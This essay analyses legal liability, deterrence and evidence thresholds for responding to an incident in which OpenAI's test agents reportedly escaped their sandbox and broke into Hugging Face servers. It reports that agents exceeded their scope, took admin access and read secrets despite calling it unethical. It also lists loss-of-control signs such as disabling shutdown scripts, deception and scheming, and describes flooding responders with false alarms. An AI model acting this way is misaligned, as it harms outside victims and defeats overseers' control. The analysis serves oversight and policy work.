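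Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt." The substitution matters because American law often treats a crime an employee commits on the job as the company's own. An AI agent is not an employee, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI carries out an intrusion. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

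Cohen and colleagues are more open to one. They point to a clause covering anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and an internet connection. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which would be the hard part.

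Both of their precedents involve defendants who deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox to keep them in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread much further than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a car. Prosecutors relying on these cases would probably need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue. The published record doesn't show this, although the staff who let the test run on in June knew that agents were moving through OpenAI's own network.

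Elimu Kajunju, an AI and cybersecurity lawyer, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its models could act this way. That is a good argument that later companies were reckless or negligent, but knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from intending a particular break-in. An executive order President Trump signed on June 2 directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

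British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that a person commits the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend unauthorized access. The law firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should become a crime.

### Negligence and the states' cases

Negligence is a more plausible claim because it doesn't require intent. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff's injury. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove a violation of that law, and it excludes claims about negligently designed software. Negligence cases would therefore mostly rest on state law.

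Hugging Face would have strong evidence of a breach of duty, because OpenAI let its tests continue after the June alert and restarted them in July only a day after repairing the Artifactory server. The amount Hugging Face had to rebuild makes the harm fairly clear. OpenAI could reply that it never expected agents to attack Hugging Face, or that Hugging Face's slow response made the damage worse. California courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the two sides might also argue about whether a compromised server counts as damaged property.

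OpenAI could not simply blame the AI. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff must still prove the case, and defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects negligence to matter more than strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. He told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Under negligence, plaintiffs would have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult while the industry is still working out its safety practices.

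Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by late September, so the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a complaint in San Francisco on September 29, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says that LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

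LASST faces two obstacles. The offense it cites requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly", and the ban on blaming the AI doesn't establish that OpenAI did. LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this may be the easier obstacle.

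By August 3, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether the company's safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over other matters, asked a court on September 28 to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

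California sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the company's announcement. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

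Bonta can prove deception by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did, which avoids the hardest part of a hacking case, showing that someone wanted to break into Hugging Face. What the company knew will probably still matter for the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the June alert is likely to be important evidence for that.

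### Whom a penalty can deter

A threat of punishment deters a target only if the target knows about the threat, cares about the penalty and believes it can avoid the penalty by behaving differently. It isn't clear that an AI agent meets these conditions. Deleting one copy may not matter to the others, and an agent that wants to finish its task might respond to a threat of shutdown by hiding better. The July attack did not really test deterrence, because nobody had threatened the agents. But the attack went ahead even though some of them recognized in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", according to LASST's complaint, which cites the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

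Developers can be deterred, because they have money and reputations to lose and can change how their agents behave. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But a company that cares only about its own costs will buy it only if it expects to pay for more than half of the harm. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone will trace an accident to it and win in court, the safeguard saves it only $8 million a year, too little to justify buying it.

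Even though it comes too late to stop the attack in progress, better attribution would make developers more careful if they also faced a realistic chance of losing in court, or at least of an expensive scandal. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies toward better testing and controls, as it has done in computer security. But the threat of lawsuits could also discourage companies from looking for their own accidents. Courts and regulators could reduce that risk by being more lenient with companies that search their records and report promptly.

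Responsibility can also extend beyond the developer. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel, told Axios that leading AI labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer may be abroad and may have had no say in how someone used the model. A cloud company that hosts an attacking agent is usually easier to find. If it had to pay for damage done after it ignored a credible warning, it would have a reason to act before anyone knew who its customer was.

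## How much evidence each response should require

A cloud company that receives a warning about a customer's agent usually can't tell right away whether the warning is correct. How sure the company should be before acting depends on how much harm acting would prevent if the warning is right and how much it would cause if the warning is wrong. A defender cancelling a key and a government considering retaliation can make the same comparison, but they will need very different amounts of evidence.

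### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that the responder is right, *B* the harm that acting prevents in that case, and *C* the harm that acting causes if the responder is wrong. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Even a justified response can have side effects, such as an outage, so *B* should be what is left after subtracting them.

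Suppose a company thinks an intruder may have copied one of its keys. Replacing the key would do 1 unit of harm if it wasn't copied and prevent 100 if it was. The company should replace the key if the chance that it was copied is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose instead that a government is considering retaliation. Hitting an innocent state would do 1,000 units of harm, and hitting the guilty one would prevent 200 by discouraging further attacks. The government should be more than 83% sure (1,000/1,200) that it has identified the guilty state before it retaliates.

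These numbers are invented for illustration, as are the others in this table. Only the ratio between *C* and *B* affects the result.

| Response | Harm if wrong (*C*) | Harm prevented if right (*B*) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Pause an AI company's test | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Isolate a hospital's login server | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Disable a stranger's server | 150 | 50 | 75% |
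| Retaliate against a state | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |

Responses aimed at a particular party are harder to justify, because the activity must be hostile and that party must be behind it. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that the activity is hostile and 70% sure that, if so, it comes from a certain company's agents. The probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. That is easily enough to ask the company to pause its agents, but if the suspect were a state, it would be too little to justify retaliation. Even complete certainty that the activity was hostile would only raise the figure to 70%. If investigators remained 95% sure of hostility, they would have to be about 88% sure of the culprit to reach 83%.

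With a suspected rogue AI, punishment may also depend on whether anyone intended the attack. If investigators think there is a 60% chance that the suspected party intended it, the probability that all three things are true falls to 40%.

### Undoing a mistake, and waiting to avoid one

A mistake does less harm if responders can undo it, so when they aren't sure, they should prefer a reversible response, such as isolating a machine instead of erasing it.

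They can also wait for more evidence. Suppose an investigation would settle the question, but a real attacker would do additional harm *D* in the meantime. Acting now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, as before. Waiting and then acting only if the suspicion is right is worth *p*(*B* − *D*). Waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *pD*, which means that the expected loss from acting by mistake is greater than the expected harm from the delay.

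For the stolen key, at a probability of 0.67, waiting makes sense only if the intruder would do less than about 0.5 units of harm in the meantime. An intruder capable of doing 100 units could do more than that within minutes. For retaliation, even at a probability of 0.9, waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than about 111 units, which is more than half of what retaliation could achieve. Retaliation usually doesn't stop the attack in progress, so a government may lose very little by investigating for a few more weeks. It should therefore often keep investigating after its evidence has passed the threshold, unless it has little hope of learning more.

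On June 27, OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the test behind the suspicious scanning. According to OpenAI, the agents had obtained administrator access to the Artifactory server the day before, and they first used it to run their own code there on June 29. Stopping the test would have delayed some results, and the company could have got them later by running it again. The on-call staff didn't know what would happen next, but a pause would have done so little harm that they didn't need much evidence to justify it.

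### What courts ask for

Legal systems also tend to demand more proof for more serious consequences.

| Standard | What the evidence must show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing | A brief police stop in the United States |
| Prima facie evidence | Enough to establish a fact unless the other side rebuts it | Getting a claim past its first stage |
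| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than false | Most American civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Some civil cases with grave consequences, such as ending a parent's rights |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt remains | Criminal convictions |

Courts rarely attach percentages to these standards, apart from preponderance, which means more than 50%. But the formula also gives the ratio of harms that a given threshold implies. A threshold of *t* is right if *C* is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as large as *B*, so a 50% threshold is right if a mistaken judgment and a missed one are equally bad. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means about 95%, the standard implies that convicting an innocent person is about 19 times as bad as letting a guilty one go. The English jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one, which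 gives a threshold of about 91%.

International law has no agreed standard of proof for blaming a state for a cyberattack. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a joint study by Chinese and European researchers, describes a prevailing view that harsher responses require stronger proof. Governments have been vague about how much proof is enough. The Czech Republic asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty", and Estonia wants reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

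ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarizes a paper for NATO's cyber defense center in which Jeremy Davis argues that current law has it backward by requiring stronger evidence for countermeasures than for military force. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law however careful it was, which in effect demands proof beyond reasonable doubt. A state that uses military force in self-defense only has to have acted reasonably, so an honest mistake doesn't break the law. Davis would require a preponderance of the evidence for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defense.

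Davis is right that a mistaken military strike usually does more harm than a mistaken countermeasure. However, a state under armed attack may also lose far more by holding back, which is a fair reason to accept weaker proof during the attack. That reason mostly disappears once the attack is over.

The Tallinn Manual is an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. As GCSP notes, it instead says that the more serious the original breach, the more confident a state should be in its evidence before responding. This makes more sense if a graver accusation usually leads to a harsher response. Otherwise it seems odd, because stopping a worse attack does more good.

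### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts describe uncertainty in terms of likelihood, which is how probable a conclusion is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence for it is. According to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, American analysts are supposed to keep the two out of the same sentence to avoid confusion.

Likelihood is the *p* in the formula. A table in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) matches common words for likelihood to percentages. "Probable" covers 55% to 80%, so an official who says a country was "probably" responsible is giving a likelihood below the 83% threshold in the example above.

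Confidence is a better guide than probability to whether to wait for more evidence. Sophos, a security company that uses a scale adapted from American intelligence, associates high confidence with consistent reporting from several good sources, few gaps and little potential for deception, but notes that such a judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not sufficiently corroborated. According to the 2021 table, new sources would only refine a high-confidence judgment but could substantially change a medium-confidence one. If two analysts both think that a state is 85% likely to be guilty, but one has high confidence and the other medium, the second has more reason to keep looking.

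The US government's 2018 *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, borrows the language of the courts to define its levels:

- **High:** the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative.
- **Moderate:** the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- **Low:** more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

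Under this guide, moderate confidence would justify a good deal of defensive work and perhaps a private warning to the suspect, but retaliation would need high confidence. The shared vocabulary can mislead, though, because according to Dark Reading, intelligence assessments don't use the same standard of proof as courts. Analysts may be highly confident because of an intercepted call that no prosecutor could show a jury.

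The evidence is also hard to compare. American investigators look at an attacker's methods, malware, infrastructure and likely intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. RAND found no standard way to assess attribution evidence and no universal measure of confidence, so two organizations that both report "high confidence" may mean different things.

Governments often accuse someone of a cyber operation without saying how sure they are. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, examined 164 official accusations by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States and found that only a few gave a likelihood or a level of confidence. Without that information, outsiders usually can't tell whether the evidence was strong enough for the response that followed.

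### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In June, OpenAI's responders let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company adopted a rule under which they would have to justify letting such a test continue.

Software monitors the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff can end the test immediately. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show "conclusively" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

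This rule reverses the burden of proof. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, the rule requires a pause whenever the chance of a real incident is above about 1%. That threshold would be right if a real incident did about 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, which seems reasonable for agents with hacking skills and a possible route to the internet.

The rule would probably have helped on July 19, when OpenAI began stopping tests more than five hours after the first alert. A 30-minute deadline would have expired just over two hours before the agents read the company's stored secrets. Staff would still have had to work out which tests to pause.

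Half an hour can also be too long, since the PaperCut agents took over one network in five minutes. Whether staff should investigate before pausing depends on what fraction of alerts are real. Suppose a needless pause does 5 units of harm. If one in ten alerts is real, a quick check is worthwhile when a real incident would do less than 45 units of harm during the check. If half are real, it is worthwhile only when that harm would be less than 5 units. Responders should therefore pause at once when an alert looks as likely to be real as not, and use the 30 minutes to investigate more doubtful alerts.

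OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." That would avoid the delay of waiting for a person who might recognize a false alarm before the test is shut down.

The rule suits OpenAI's own tests because OpenAI has the logs, owns the machines and can restart whatever it pauses. Some scholars have proposed a similar reversal between states, arguing that a country whose infrastructure was used to launch an attack should have to prove it was not responsible because it has better access to the facts. GCSP concludes that this is not established law. It would also be a bad basis for retaliation, because attackers often work through other people's machines. A better demand is that the country stop an attack coming from its infrastructure, which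 it can do without admitting blame. The study's European researchers think the law already supports this demand.

### Warning signs

A threshold is useful only if responders can estimate the probability. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists seven kinds of behavior that could show people are losing control of an AI. It uses a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to get early warning of attacks. In that method, an "indicator" is something to watch for, and an "indication" is evidence that it has happened.

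The table gives examples based on the report's descriptions. The last column is an estimate of who could normally observe each one.

| Indicator | What it might look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Unexpected connections, unusual requests for permissions, stolen data | The operator, and often the victim |
| Self-preserving behavior | The AI disables a shutdown script or hides an error | The operator |
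| Manipulation | The AI targets vulnerable users or recruits other AIs to gain access | Users and the operator |
| Deception | The AI gives different answers in tests and in real use | Anyone who can compare the two |
| Scheming | Missing reasoning records or invented explanations | Whoever can read the AI's reasoning |
| Goal misgeneralization | The AI does what it learned in training, in a situation where that causes harm | The operator, after the AI meets a new situation |
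| Model and behavior drift | Unrecorded changes to the model, or gradually worsening behavior | The developer |

Unauthorized resource acquisition is the most useful of these signs to a victim, because it leaves traces in ordinary logs. Detecting most of the others requires access to the AI or its records. Hugging Face could see an intruder taking credentials, but couldn't have checked whether the intruder behaved differently in tests.

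Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose one test in 1,000 is out of control, and each of three signs is ten times as likely in such a test as in a normal one. Seeing one sign raises the probability that the test is out of control to about 1%, two raise it to 9% and three to 50%. Under the illustrative thresholds above, two signs are enough to pause a test, and three are about enough to isolate an important server. But this assumes the signs are independent. If one faulty sensor produced all three, they should count as one.

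Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a similar idea in their warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5. One criterion for Level 3 is two indicators in the same system, and one criterion for Level 4 is three indicators in a single case. The scale also has a threshold above which nobody can return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. Responders should try to act before a system crosses that threshold, while they can still undo their mistakes.

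The scale describes the overall risk from AI and would need some changes before a security team could use it to decide how to respond to a single alert. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research, while the higher levels mostly require incidents in real use. But the July intrusion began in a research test and still reached another company's production servers. What an agent can reach seems a better guide to how quickly to respond than whether its developer has released it.

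The report also argues that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national priority. By the formula, a 5% chance justifies a precaution if the harm prevented is at least 19 times the harm of a mistake. Monitoring and emergency planning would easily meet that threshold if the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Shutting down the internet might not, since the shutdown could be a catastrophe too.

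### The numbers are guesses

Nobody can measure the harm of retaliating against the wrong country, so the formula can make a guess look more scientific than it is. Errors in the estimate matter less for some responses than for others. If the estimate of *C* for revoking a key is ten times too low, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%, and a company that thinks theft is fairly likely should still revoke the key. For retaliation, an error of ten times in either direction moves the threshold anywhere from 33% to 98%. The formula therefore can't give a government an exact threshold for retaliation, but it does show that the threshold depends mostly on how bad a mistaken attack would be. A government should require a wide margin above whatever threshold it calculates.

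Responders may also ignore harm to other people. In the table, pausing a test causes a loss of 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. If 90 of those 100 units would fall on outsiders and the company ignored them, its threshold for pausing would rise from 5% to 33%. Liability for damage to others would push the threshold back toward 5%.

Some responses shouldn't depend only on expected harm. The expected-harm formula could justify jailing someone who is 60% likely to be guilty if the next attack would be terrible enough. Courts are correct to refuse this reasoning, because a defendant has a right not to be punished on weak evidence. The formula works best for temporary measures that affect property and access, and it shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for punishing people.

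### Deliberate false alarms

If a company shuts down a service on weak evidence, an attacker can try to trigger a shutdown by producing that evidence. For example, some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone can lock out the owner by entering wrong ones. Similarly, a competitor could send a company's agents suspicious-looking messages to get them paused. An AI agent could set off alarms in one place to distract responders from another, or set off so many that responders stop paying attention.

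An attacker can defeat a low threshold by adding false alarms. Suppose pausing a test is worthwhile when an alert has at least a 5% chance of being real. If one alert in ten is real, pausing automatically makes sense. If the attacker adds enough false alarms that only one in 100 is real, automatic pauses do more harm than good. Responders who then raise the threshold may miss the real attack, which could be what the attacker wanted.

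The best defense is probably to narrow the responses that require little evidence. An attacker gains much less from a pause of one agent than from a pause of all a company's agents. OpenAI is building tools that can stop tests by type of agent, workload or task, which should help. Companies can also restore service quickly once they have checked an alert, and keep a backup for anything they can't do without.

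Some alarms are also harder to fake than others. Someone who uses a decoy password hidden on a server has shown that they were on the server, so the alarm this triggers isn't really false. For disruptive responses, such as isolating a hospital's login server, defenders can require two signals from separate systems. An attacker who can trigger both has probably already done enough to justify some response.

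Retaliation should require strong evidence of who is responsible, because someone could plant false clues to start a conflict between two countries.

### Rewarding delay

High thresholds have the opposite problem, because a culprit can avoid retaliation by keeping the evidence just below 83%. A company or government that holds the important logs can benefit by withholding them.

Meanwhile, defenders can keep using the responses that require little evidence, so the attacker isn't left undisturbed. The evidence may also improve later. Lin points out that attackers can't be sure of staying hidden, and that this risk makes deterrence possible.

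Governments can also take smaller steps first. In August and September 2016, the Obama administration reportedly warned Russia privately about its hacking of the Democratic National Committee before blaming it publicly in October, as Eichensehr recounts. A mistaken private warning does less harm than a mistaken public accusation. Public accusations are also harder to treat as a small step because they create pressure to go further, so a government that names a state should have evidence good enough for the response it is likely to be pushed into.

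Investigators can discourage stalling by setting a deadline for the party with the logs and treating a refusal as weak evidence against that party. A refusal is only weak evidence because a company may be protecting its customers' privacy, and a government may be protecting its spies. Regulators can also require companies to preserve and hand over records, which would make the facts available without punishing anyone on suspicion. Some culprits will still escape punishment because the evidence never becomes strong enough. The threshold is set at 83% despite this because punishing an innocent state would do more harm than letting a culprit escape.
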